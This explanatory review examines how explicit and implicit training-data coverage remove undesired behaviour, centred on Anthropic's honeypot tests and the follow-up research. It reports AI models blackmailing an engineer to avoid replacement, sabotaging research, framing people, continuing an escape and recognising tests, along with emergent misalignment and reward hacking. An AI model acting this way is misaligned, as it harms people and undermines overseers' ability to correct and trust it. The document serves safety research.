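# Explicit and implicit coverage in training data: when training removes an undesired behaviour

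## What does it mean for training data to cover a behaviour explicitly or implicitly?

Pretraining on a large body of text gives a language model its knowledge and command of language, and further training shapes how it behaves as an assistant. Sometimes a behaviour the developer does not want remains after both stages. The developer can then give the behaviour explicit coverage in the training data by collecting situations in which the model misbehaves and training it to respond differently in them. Or the developer can rely on implicit coverage, which means training on other material, such as good advice or documents about the model's values, and expecting the behaviour to fade as a side effect.

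Anthropic's Claude 4 models, released in May 2025, are the example most often discussed in later work on this distinction. Their safety training consisted almost entirely of chat, in which the model answers a user's messages. In tests, some of the models acted as agents, carrying out a task over several steps with tools such as an email program, and blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being replaced. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute the blackmail mainly to the scarcity of agent tasks in the safety training data. They also considered whether some part of the training was accidentally rewarding such behaviour, but came to think this less likely.

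### The blackmail test

The test begins with a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any message from a user. In the version that Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes, Claude Opus 4 is an assistant at a fictional company, and the system prompt tells it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model can read company emails. Some imply that the company will soon take it offline and replace it with a new AI system. Others imply that the engineer in charge of the replacement is having an extramarital affair, and the model has to connect these facts itself.

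When Opus 4 had more options, it strongly preferred ethical ways of staying in service, such as emailing pleas to key decision-makers. Anthropic therefore built the scenario so that the model could only resort to blackmail or accept being replaced. In that scenario, it threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs, even when the emails described a more capable successor that shared its values. It did so more often when the emails implied that the successor had different values.

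Blackmail became one scenario in a wider set, the agentic misalignment evaluation. Anthropic later recounted that the original set also included corporate espionage and murder, while Kutasov and colleagues average over three scenarios: blackmail, sabotage of research, and framing someone for a crime. In their printed blackmail transcripts, the model's goal is to serve American interests, and a man named Kyle is about to wipe it with the approval of the company's chief executive. When a model resorts to blackmail, its written reasoning typically includes that being wiped would end its service to the goal and that using the affair could count as blackmail, but it goes ahead because the stakes are high. So, at least in transcripts like this one, the model recognises the act as blackmail, and the fault lies in how it weighs that against the stakes.

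Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same research, puts the highest blackmail rate at 96%, again for Opus 4. Neither figure estimates how often the model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. The Next Web (2026) makes this point about the 96%, noting that the researchers had given the models both the pressure to blackmail and the compromising information to do it with. Anthropic itself found that such extreme actions were rare in the final Opus 4 and difficult to elicit.

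A test like this is a honeypot evaluation. It offers the model an unethical way to reach its goal and records whether the model takes it. Blackmail is the target behaviour here, meaning the undesired behaviour the developer wants training to remove. An eliciting prompt is one on which the model shows the target behaviour at a measurable rate before the corrective training.

There is an exact way to write that rate. *How to train your model organism* (2026) deals with model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give an undesired behaviour so that they can test methods on them. In slightly simplified notation, its measure is

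r(M) = E[ 1{ M(x) ∈ Y(x) } ], with x drawn from D.

Here D is a distribution of prompts, M(x) is the model's response to prompt x, and Y(x) is the set of responses to x that count as the behaviour. The term in braces is 1 if the response is in that set and 0 otherwise, and E takes the average. The 84% is an estimate of r for Opus 4 when D contains one version of one scenario. The same model can have a very different rate with a different D, so a claim that training "removed" a behaviour is always about some set of prompts. The paper also measures the rate on prompts without the triggering feature, since a model that gives the bad response everywhere is not reacting to the trigger. For the blackmail test, a control could be the same inbox without the news of the replacement.

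### What goes into training

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate the responses in a set of prompt-response pairs. For the blackmail problem, a pair might consist of a honeypot scenario and a response in which the assistant doesn't blackmail anyone.

Reinforcement learning (RL) uses prompts and a method of scoring responses. The model writes its own responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Most of the Claude 4 safety data was for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the scores are based on human judgements of which responses are better.

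Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) trains a model on documents that a language model has written to resemble pretraining text, such as blog posts, academic papers, podcast transcripts and stories. The model learns to predict the text, as it did in pretraining, and the text need not include a user or an assistant. Kutasov and colleagues apply SDF to a base model, which has only been pretrained, and then use SFT on a small, general set of conversations so that the model can chat.

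These methods also differ in whose responses the model learns from. On-policy data are responses sampled from the model as it trains, and off-policy data are responses from any other source. RL as described here is on-policy. SFT usually trains on a fixed set of responses, which makes it off-policy even if an earlier copy of the same model wrote them.

### Two kinds of coverage and their other names

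Training data cover a behaviour explicitly when they contain prompts that elicit it, or close copies of those prompts, and the training signal favours a different response. Including blackmail scenarios in RL would not count as explicit coverage if the developer scored only the politeness of the emails, because that score would not favour responses without blackmail. Training data cover a behaviour implicitly when they contain no prompts that elicit it and the developer expects the behaviour to change by generalisation from other examples.

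Papers more often use the terms "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution". The training distribution is the range of prompts, with their relative frequencies, from which the training examples come. A test is out-of-distribution if it differs from those examples in some stated way, such as in topic, format, tools or the model's role. It is important to state the difference, as *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) does. Its training conversations consist of one question and one answer, and the paper lists three ways the agentic misalignment evaluation differs from them: it involves long stretches of tool use, the model discovers the chance to misbehave instead of being told about it in the prompt, and the model must accept its own replacement if it declines to misbehave.

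Whether a test is "out-of-distribution" depends on the training set, so the same test can be out-of-distribution for one model but not another. The blackmail scenario was far from anything in Claude 4's chat data. Anthropic later trained the released models Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 partly on scenarios built like the honeypots, so the blackmail scenario was no longer a held-out test for those two models. A held-out test is one whose prompts, and preferably whose kind of situation, the developer has kept out of training.

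Another common pair of terms is "targeted" and "untargeted". Anthropic's system card contrasts the "ordinary training process" with "targeted mitigations" that Anthropic added late for a different problem, a model's readiness to continue an escape from Anthropic's servers once it believed one was under way. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) applies the terms to behaviours rather than data. The targeted behaviour is the one that a prompt or a round of training is meant to produce, and an untargeted behaviour is one that may accompany it.

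### Three questions that place a dataset

Real datasets do not fit neatly into either definition. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* orders its tests by their distance from the training data, and a scale like this is more accurate than two categories. Three questions help to place a dataset on such a scale.

A training example can match the failing case in topic, format, or the position the model is in, but differ in other ways. It is also hard to know beforehand which features matter. Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 in a scenario where it could sabotage cancer research, and changed only the AI's name. The model behaved worse under other names than under the name Claude, and few people would have thought to vary the assistant's name in a safety dataset.

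In RL on honeypot scenarios, the model sometimes shows the bad behaviour during training, and a suitable score then makes that response less likely. It is less clear whether the model shows the behaviour during SFT on the same scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues sampled responses from the model and used another model as a judge to discard every transcript in which the assistant misbehaved, so the training data contained only good conduct. The data still count as explicit coverage because the prompts could draw out the bad behaviour, but the model never received a penalty for producing it.

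Training data can differ in whether it states the principle behind a behaviour. A response can show the right action with or without giving reasons for it, and a document can discuss the reasons at length without showing the action. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) treats this as a separate variable and compares training on the reason for a behaviour with training on examples alone. Its simplest case is a formatting rule that the final answer goes in a box. The training data can show boxed answers to mathematics problems with or without the reason for boxing them, and the test is whether the model also boxes its answers to prompts outside mathematics.

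Five datasets, all of them used in the work on the blackmail problem, show how the answers combine.

Synthetic honeypots match the test most closely. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios with its structure, each giving the assistant a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. In one, an AI that assesses damage to fishing vessels is about to compete with a rival system for all the repair work in its region, and staff emails suggest sabotaging the rival. The assistant weighs its goals and briefly declines, citing integrity. In another, the assistant refuses to falsify performance data. It explains that it opposes deception, that the change would falsify records, and that it can object through proper channels. The researchers had added instructions about ethics when sampling this second response, then deleted them before training. Both situations match the test about equally well,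 but the second response shows the principle behind the refusal much more clearly.

In chat advice on ethical dilemmas, which Kutasov and colleagues call "difficult advice", the user faces the dilemma instead of the model. In one transcript, a security architect for a power grid asks whether to let automated defences act on more of the network without human sign-off. Claude declines to name a threshold, says the decision belongs with the operations teams, the leadership and perhaps regulators, and suggests ways to speed up approval. Like the blackmail test, this conversation involves human oversight, but here the model has no tools to misuse, nobody is replacing it, and the worst it can do is give bad advice.

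Documents about a model's principles cover a behaviour less directly. Anthropic publishes a constitution that sets out how Claude should think, behave and rank its priorities. Kutasov and colleagues generated documents that discuss this constitution, along with stories about AIs that act in its spirit. The stories are not specifically about blackmail. These texts convey only the principles and contain no prompt for the model to answer, so the model cannot misbehave during this training.

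The harmful chat requests come from RL. A user asks for something dangerous or tries to trick the model into providing it, and harmless responses score higher. Kutasov and colleagues kept the user messages but added longer, more varied system prompts and definitions of tools that were never useful for the task. These prompts superficially look more like an agent's work, but a human is always in the conversation and the model never has to act on its own. The model may well misbehave during training by helping with the request, but that is a different fault from blackmail.

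Ordinary instruction data, such as help with mathematics and code, do not match the test in any of these ways. Developers include them to make the model useful and able to converse. They count as implicit coverage only if someone expects them to change the target behaviour, which is not normally the case.

| Dataset | Does the situation match the blackmail test? | Can the model show the target behaviour in training? | Is the principle stated? | Coverage |
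|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots | Closely | In RL, yes; in filtered SFT, the prompts invite it but the responses never show it | Varies with the response | Explicit |
| Chat advice on ethical dilemmas | In theme; the user faces the dilemma | No | Usually, as reasons for the advice | Implicit |
| Documents about principles | No | No | Yes, at length | Implicit |
| Harmful chat requests with unused tools | In surface format | No, though it can show another fault | Not as a rule | Implicit |
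| Ordinary instruction data | No | No | No | None intended |

### Breadth, size and closeness

Closeness, in the sense of the first column of answers, is different from a dataset's size (the number of examples or the amount of text) and its breadth (the number of different kinds of situation). The synthetic honeypots are close to the failing case and numerous, but narrow, because every scenario has the same structure. They came to about 30 million tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) in the main comparisons and about 85 million in a larger version. The advice data came to 3 million tokens. The documents, which are further from the test than either of these, eventually exceeded 300 million.

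A claim that a dataset is broad needs to specify in what respect, just as a claim that something is "out-of-distribution" does. The original harmful chat requests were diverse in topic, but nearly all had the same format, with the request in the user's message and little or no system prompt. Adding tools and system prompts made the format more varied without adding any new user requests.

A dataset can grow without covering more kinds of behaviour. *StepSafe* (2026), which concerns timely intervention when an AI agent is about to do something unsafe, reports both the number and the kinds of examples in its training data. Its red-teaming, the deliberate search for failures, added 512 unsafe records of agents at work, each paired with a harmless counterpart. The additions went mostly to faults that had been rare. The share of reporting faults grew 7.9 times, and that of failures in responding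 to incidents grew 3.2 times. Yet environmental harm remained almost absent, as did cases in which the agent's own governing instructions were defective. A few hundred more records of the same kinds would not have filled these gaps. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) selects safety examples to mix into later fine-tuning by the type of response they show, refusal or compliance, and by their spread across categories of harm. It treats the number of examples as a separate matter.

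These properties tend to vary together, which makes comparisons between explicit and implicit coverage hard to interpret. The honeypot and advice datasets differ in how close they are to the test, but also in size, in who faces the dilemma, and in how the responses were produced, since Claude rewrote each piece of advice with access to the relevant part of the constitution. Kutasov and colleagues controlled for size by repeating some of their measurements with every dataset cut to exactly 8,000 transcripts. This does not equalise the care that went into the responses, which could explain a gap between the two datasets as easily as their distance from the test could.

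## How can training on some prompts change behaviour on others?

Training on a prompt can change a model's response to it directly, through a score or a sample response. It can also change responses to prompts that aren't in the training data, because a language model uses the same parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) for every prompt.

### The direct signal

RL for language models mostly builds on the policy gradient, which is the average

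g = E[ A(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x) ], with x drawn from D and y drawn from π(· | x).

D is the distribution of training prompts, x is one prompt, y is a response that the model samples, and π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives that response. ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters, so ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the log probability of y fastest. The advantage A(x, y) is how much better the response scored than a baseline, often the average score of several responses to the same prompt. Training moves the parameters slightly along g, which makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

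No developer can compute this average exactly, so training averages over a finite number of rollouts, each consisting of a prompt and one sampled response. A response that never appears in a rollout adds nothing to the sum, so training never directly penalises it, however badly it would have scored. It may still lose probability when other responses to the same prompt gain, since the probabilities have to add up to one. If the prompt is missing from D, this indirect pressure is absent too.

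Suppose a developer runs 100,000 rollouts, 0.05% of the prompts are eliciting prompts, and the model misbehaves on 4% of those. Only 50 rollouts use an eliciting prompt, and on average 2 show the behaviour. There is a 13% chance that none do. If the share of eliciting prompts is 2% instead, 2,000 rollouts use one and about 80 show the behaviour. The training signal also weakens as the behaviour becomes rarer. Once the rate on eliciting prompts has fallen from 4% to 0.1%, another 100,000 rollouts with the same 2% share would contain only about 2 bad responses.

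SFT's gradient is the average of ∇ log π(y* | x), where y* is the response that the dataset supplies, so SFT can train a model on responses it might never have produced by itself. This matters most when good responses are rare. If a model blackmailed someone in every run, RL would have no better response to reinforce, but a developer could write one for SFT. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 84% of runs, which left RL some better responses to reinforce. The weakness of SFT is that no term in its gradient targets the bad response, which loses probability only because the supplied one gains it.

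### How a step on one prompt affects another

A small SFT step on the pair (x, y) changes the parameters by η ∇ log π(y | x), where η is the learning rate, or step size. For another response y′ to another prompt x′, the effect is approximately

Δ log π(y′ | x′) ≈ η ∇ log π(y′ | x′) · ∇ log π(y | x).

The dot is an inner product, which is positive if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, negative if they point in broadly opposite directions, and zero if they are perpendicular. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, derives this kind of formula by treating the log probability as linear near the current parameters, which leaves an error of order η². If η is 0.01 and the inner product is 5, the log probability rises by 0.05, and a response with a probability of 4% goes to about 4.2%. If the inner product is −5, the probability drops to about 3.8%. In RL the same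 expression applies with A(x, y) as an extra factor, so penalising a threat in one situation makes threats in another less likely only if the inner product of their gradients is positive.

With explicit coverage, x′ = x and y′ = y, so the inner product is the squared length of a gradient. This can't be negative, so a small enough step on an example never hurts that example. For any other example, which the step can cover only implicitly, the inner product can be positive or negative.

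Ren splits the effect into the similarity between the two inputs, measured by the model's gradients, the gap between the model's prediction on the training example and the target, and a normalising factor. When the gap is small, the effect on other inputs is small, which is one reason to doubt that training on prompts where a model already behaves well will change its behaviour much on others. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, proves that one-step influence is symmetric. A single step on a piece of advice would then change a honeypot response as much as a step on the honeypot response would change the advice. The paper also cites *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) for evidence that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly stable during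 fine-tuning. Without some such stability, the one-step formula would be of little use for predicting the effect of thousands of steps.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests may also make it refuse harmless ones that resemble them, a fault known as over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) analyses over-refusal with the same formula. Because a language model produces a sequence of tokens rather than one label, the paper simplifies the analysis by following only the first token of the response.

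Prompts with similar gradients are not necessarily similar in meaning to a human reader, so a developer can't tell from the content of two prompts how much training on one will affect the other. Matelsky, Ungar and Kording (2024), in *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning*, tested this by fine-tuning on individual samples and measuring what changed. They had listed properties that a sensible learner should have, including that influence should shrink with semantic distance and that changes should be logically consistent. Both simple image networks and a modern language model violated these properties, though prompting partly repaired the failure.

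### Two rules that fit the same data

Suppose every training prompt is a chat and the training signal favours responses without blackmail. The rules "never blackmail" and "never blackmail in chat" both fit these data perfectly. They allow the same responses on every training prompt, so more chat data of the same sort will not separate them, a problem called underdetermination. Which rule the model ends up closer to depends on its inductive bias, meaning whatever in the architecture, the pretraining and the training algorithm makes some solutions easier to reach than others.

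In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) produced what they describe as the first experimental demonstrations of this problem in RL agents. Their best-known case uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned identical rewards. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

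Even "go right" was only one of several rules that fitted the training levels. The agent might have learned to head for the wall at the end, so the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent walked through it all 114 times it got there. But the critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward during training, had learned a different wrong rule from the same levels. It gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to its estimates.

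Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of agents and varied the share of training levels in which the coin was placed at random. When the coin was moved in just 2% of levels, the agents ran past it far less often at test time. Moving it in more levels helped further, though less steeply. This experiment measures the effect of explicit coverage, because only in those levels can an agent go right without getting the coin.

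The zero end of the curve calls for some caution. An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it, so the researchers also worked out how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. Even the agent that had never seen a moved coin got the coin somewhat more often than that. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the training on 100,000 levels and found a similar gap, with its agent getting the coin in 59.13% of levels against 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that its agent was just better at avoiding monsters and lava, and notes that it ran straight past coins.

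Moving the coin everywhere may not be necessary. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues (2022) spread the coin over the rightmost 20% of the level, and the agent then coped with coins anywhere. But in a maze game where the target was a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues found that the agent kept using location as a guide until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region of the maze. The amount of variation needed and the feature the agent learns to follow both seem to depend on the task. Another agent, trained to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of cases, and it's hard to see how anyone could have predicted that it would follow colour rather than shape.

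The CoinRun networks were small, learned from pixels and had no prior knowledge of coins. A language model has been trained on a lot of text about blackmail before safety training begins, so "never blackmail" might well be the simpler rule for it. The CoinRun results don't settle whether it is, but they show that a model can behave perfectly in training while following the wrong rule, and that including a small share of the right cases can make a large difference.

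### What learning theory can guarantee

There is a formal result about training in one domain and testing in another, which Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) prove in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It concerns classifiers that give each input one of two labels. Let S be the source domain, where the training data come from, and T the target domain. For a classifier h, ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are its error rates in the two domains. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the available class H satisfies

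ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d̂(U_S, U_T) + 4 √[ (2d log(2m′) + log(2/δ)) / m′ ] + λ.

- d̂ is a measure of how far apart the domains are for this class of classifiers. U_S and U_T are samples of m′ unlabelled inputs from each domain. Take the two classifiers in H whose rate of disagreement differs most between the samples, and double the difference.
- The square root is an allowance for using samples. In it, d is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way.
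- λ is the combined error, over both domains, of the one classifier that does best on the two together. If it is large, no classifier does well on both, and training on the source alone offers no hope.

Suppose chat is the source domain and honeypots are the target. One model never blackmails anyone, and another always does so in honeypots but never in chat. The two models agree on every chat prompt and disagree on every honeypot, so if H contains both, ½ d̂ equals 1. The bound then guarantees only that the error rate is at most 1, which is true of any model. The d̂ term therefore reflects the fact that the chat data doesn't determine how a model behaves in honeypots.

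The sampling term is no better for a large network. If the VC dimension were one billion, for example, the developer would need roughly 900 billion unlabelled prompts from each domain to get this term below 1. Ben-David and colleagues also point out that computing the divergence exactly is intractable for most reasonable classes, and they approximate it in their experiments. λ depends on errors in the target domain, so estimating it takes labelled examples from that domain, which the developer was hoping to do without. The developer can't ignore λ, because training may fail to transfer even when the divergence is zero, as *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes. The bound also applies to choosing between two labels, whereas a language model writes open-ended text. It therefore yields no usable number for the blackmail problem, but this doesn't mean that transfer will fail.

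The same paper has a more suggestive result about mixtures of source and target data. If the error on a few target examples has weight α and the error on plentiful source examples has weight 1 − α, the weighted error differs from the true target error by at most (1 − α)(½ d + λ), where d is now the true divergence. The distance between the domains therefore matters less as the weight on target data grows. In an experiment on classifying sentiment, intermediate weights did better than using only source data, only target data, or equal weights for all examples. If anything proved for two-label classifiers carries over to the blackmail problem, this result would favour adding some honeypots to a large amount of indirect data.

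### Emergent misalignment

Underdetermination can also make a model generalise too far. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained model on examples of insecure code. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then gave misaligned answers to ordinary, unrelated messages such as "I am bored". Broad harmful behaviour after training on a narrow set of bad examples is called emergent misalignment. It differs from a jailbreak, which gets a model to comply with a harmful request. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that the fine-tuned model can still refuse such requests while becoming more misaligned in open-ended conversation.

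Others have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

A model fine-tuned on reckless financial advice could learn the narrow rule "give reckless financial advice" or the broad rule "be harmful". Both fit the data, but the model often learns something like the broad rule. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) found that a model can learn the narrow rule, but they only achieved this by adding a KL penalty to the loss. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and the penalty increases the loss as the model's outputs move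 away from those of the original model. Because the penalty is computed on prompts outside the narrow topic, it discourages changes to other behaviour, which the fine-tuning data alone do not do.

The general solution had a lower training loss, held up better when the researchers perturbed it, and had more influence on the model's predictions for pretraining text. This influence suggests that pretraining had already made a general notion of harmfulness easy to reach. In a survey registered before the results came out, experts failed to predict emergent misalignment.

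Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution without a penalty. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice under several learning-rate schedules, looking for a run that fitted the training data at least as well as another but behaved clearly better elsewhere. On test sets of 200 questions or more, the largest improvement in behaviour between two such runs was about 4 points on a 100-point scale. In most of their other runs too, models that fitted the bad advice better were more misaligned. The schedule experiment covers only one model and one dataset, but its result is consistent with Soligo and colleagues' conclusion that ordinary fine-tuning tends to reach the general solution.

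Misalignment learned from training on some prompts may not be fully general. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that it decreases with distance from the training data. They took 822 real user prompts that a model could answer in a harmful way, recorded the original model's internal activations for each, and measured how far these were from the average for the training prompts. After the bad training, prompts nearer to that average drew more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, against −0.07 for the original models. These figures somewhat overstate the relationship, because the researchers averaged the scores within groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer of the network that gave the best result. Distance also did not predict the effect of paraphrasing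 a prompt or adding random tokens to the end.

Format also had a large effect. When the researchers rewrote bad advice as code, or insecure code as advice, and kept the content the same, misalignment on the usual test questions fell by 52.5% on average. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that good behaviour will spread from chat to tool use, although the result is about the spread of bad behaviour.

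The paper also contradicts Soligo and colleagues' claim that models fine-tuned on different bad datasets converge on the same internal direction for misalignment. For the Olmo model, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 would mean identical), but the similarity between medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised its misalignment from 4.48% to 15.28%, whereas removing the model's own direction lowered it to 1.30%. Convergence probably holds only among datasets in a similar format. This is still consistent with a preference for broad solutions, but how broad they are would then depend on the data.

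*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it brittle and sensitive to apparently minor properties of the training data. A handful of good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost at once, but much of this effect was an artefact of response length. Once the lengths matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. When a few good examples seem to correct a model quickly, it may therefore have picked up only the style of the new data.

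It is also unclear how much of this applies to the training of commercial models. The essay *Narrow finetuning is different* argues that when all the data are of one kind, the loss does not constrain most of the model's behaviour, so oddities can appear that a broad mixture of tasks would have prevented. One of its writers had used synthetic documents to teach models false facts, and found that the models mentioned these facts in largely unrelated conversations. When the documents were mixed with generic text, the models still believed the facts, but the facts seemed less prominent. The essay suggests testing other results in the same way, by mixing the narrow data into a broader set and checking whether the misgeneralisation survives. The check has to include prompts that resemble the bad data, because in conditional misalignment the harmful behaviour appears only when a prompt contains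 cues from the data that caused it. A commenter objected that every method of training language models except pretraining is narrow and has these faults. The reply was that narrowness is a matter of degree, and that researchers' fine-tuning is narrower still.

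## Does training directly on the failing cases remove the behaviour?

Anthropic first tried the most direct remedy for blackmail by training the model on situations like the one in the test. Kutasov and colleagues did this with Claude Sonnet 4, which had an average misalignment rate of 22% over their three test scenarios before the extra training.

### Training on honeypots

The first training set consisted of synthetic honeypots that Claude had written, in which misbehaving would either serve the assistant's goal directly or prevent a shutdown that would end its work on the goal. About 10,000 transcripts remained after filtering, and in each one the assistant turned down an opportunity to misbehave much like those in the test. SFT on these transcripts only reduced the misalignment rate from 22% to 15%.

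One possible explanation is that the model had little to learn from the transcripts. Sonnet 4 already behaved well in 78% of test runs, and the filter kept only good behaviour, so the model would probably have given many of the responses anyway. If so, Ren's analysis implies that training on them would have changed the model little.

The researchers also tried selecting transcripts with the preference model, which scores responses in reinforcement learning from human feedback, but this worked even less well. Kutasov and colleagues think the preference model of the time, like Claude itself, was poor at identifying good behaviour in these scenarios. A preference model that works well for ordinary chat may not give high scores to the right responses from an agent with access to a company's email.

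The researchers next changed the responses by sampling them with a temporary instruction about values in the system prompt. They tried separate instructions on deferring to humans, transparency, social norms, honesty, uncertainty and how to object to an unjust rule, and a longer one combining these themes. The combined instruction worked best, and SFT on the resulting data reduced the misalignment rate to about 3%. The assistant declined to misbehave in both this dataset and the original one, so the improvement came from how it declined. In the original data it often just ignored the chance to misbehave, while with the instruction it more often reasoned about its ethics and values.

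In another variant, the researchers put an instruction to "stop at nothing" in front of well-behaved responses and kept it there during training. The instruction makes misbehaviour more likely, yet training with it lowered the misalignment rate more than training without it. This fits the explanation above, since a prompt that pushes the model towards the bad response leaves more for training to correct.

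Increasing the training set from about 30 million to 85 million tokens lowered the rate to about 1%, and Kutasov and colleagues expect more data to lower it further. Most of these experiments used SFT because it is quick to iterate with, but the same prompts had similar effects in RL with suitable rewards. Explicit coverage therefore nearly removed the behaviour on scenarios like those in the training data, provided the responses were good enough.

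### Behaviour away from the honeypots

The researchers also ran an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a much wider range of faults, on Sonnet 4 and on models trained with the small and large honeypot datasets. Training on honeypots had almost eliminated misalignment on the honeypots, but it did not reduce misalignment on this assessment. The model with the best overall score for misaligned behaviour was trained on the much smaller set of advice on ethical dilemmas. Training on that set had also matched the 1% result on the honeypots.

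The released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which trained partly on synthetic honeypots, had a blackmail rate near zero. But Kutasov and colleagues found that in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or later models, which did not train on honeypots. This is weaker evidence than the experiment on Sonnet 4, because the released models differ in many other ways. Kutasov and colleagues attribute part of the improvement since Opus 4.5 to ordinary changes in training data, RL environments and rewards. Sonnet 4.5 might have behaved just as badly in those situations if it had not trained on honeypots.

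All of these results come from Anthropic's research on its own models, and some come from an internal assessment. Most of the experiments used Sonnet-class and Haiku-class models. Kutasov and colleagues list replication at other laboratories as work still to be done and warn that other developers' base models may respond differently.

### What happens to the test

Training on honeypots also makes the honeypot test less informative. After the training, the model may have become less willing in general to do wrong for the sake of its goal, or it may only have learned to behave in scenarios built like the training data. In either case, the developer would expect a misalignment rate of about 1% on the honeypots, so observing that rate doesn't help them tell which happened.

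Suppose the developer had instead trained on other data and kept the honeypots out. If the new behaviour were confined to the training data, the honeypot rate should still be about 22%, and the chance of ten clean runs would be about 8%. If the change were general and the true rate were 1%, that chance would be about 90%. Ten clean runs would therefore favour the general change by about 11 to 1, whereas after training on the honeypots they would favour neither explanation.

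Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Published tests can also end up in pretraining data, so they ran most of their experiments on models pretrained before Anthropic published the scenarios.

A model may also learn to recognise a test. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that emails designed to tempt the model into blackmail activated internal features that seemed to represent the artificial nature of the situation. According to Anthropic, this recognition grew stronger during training and influenced some of the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that suppressing the features in honeypots and longer audits increased misaligned behaviour in some cases, although the model remained at least as aligned as earlier Claude models. Training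 on thousands of scenarios structured like tests could plausibly teach a model to recognise that structure, but these findings do not establish that the honeypots had this effect.

### When the fault is narrow

Kutasov and colleagues consider explicit coverage, or training directly on the failing cases, sensible for a narrow fault such as susceptibility to one specific jailbreak. If that jailbreak is the whole problem, training only needs to make it fail, and it matters less that the test no longer provides evidence about anything else. They object to using this approach for blackmail because they regard blackmail as one symptom of a much broader failure. But a developer who has just discovered a fault may not know how broad it is.

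*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) introduced an AI agent that automates this kind of repair by fine-tuning models to correct particular safety failures. The agent reduced failure rates on sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth), political bias and one family of jailbreaks, and it did better than baselines that could not adapt their approach. The reported gains are on targeted safety evaluations, so they support direct training as a repair for known faults but provide little evidence about its effect on other faults.

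### Ten failures and their held-out tests

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides better evidence that targeted data can generalise. The researchers had AI agents try to correct ten faults in small open-weight models (roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters). For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and received its scores. The agents could not use responses from a stronger model. They knew the names of the three to five benchmarks used to score their models, but they never saw the test questions and did not know which further benchmark the researchers had held out.

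The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved, which the paper calls headroom closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

For example, one hallucination benchmark had a baseline of 0.577, which left headroom of 0.423 below a perfect score of 1. A method that raised the score to 0.75 would close 0.173 / 0.423, or about 41%, of that headroom. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these fractions across the benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method therefore could not score well by fixing one form of a fault and ignoring the others.

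| Fault | Headroom closed on the scored benchmarks | What the held-out test used |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a proxy for the real goal) | 96% | Choices between reward and ethics in text adventures |
| Deception under pressure | 82% | New incentives to deceive |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% | Agent tasks with tools |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | An unseen family of jailbreaks |
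| Social bias | 60% | Scenes with two people and new occupations |
| Privacy violation | 57% | Cases under a regulation kept out of the scored set |
| Power seeking | 41% | Unseen games from the same benchmark |
| Hallucination | 40% | Checks of summaries against their sources |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions |
| Sycophancy | 26% | False premises and repeated pushback |

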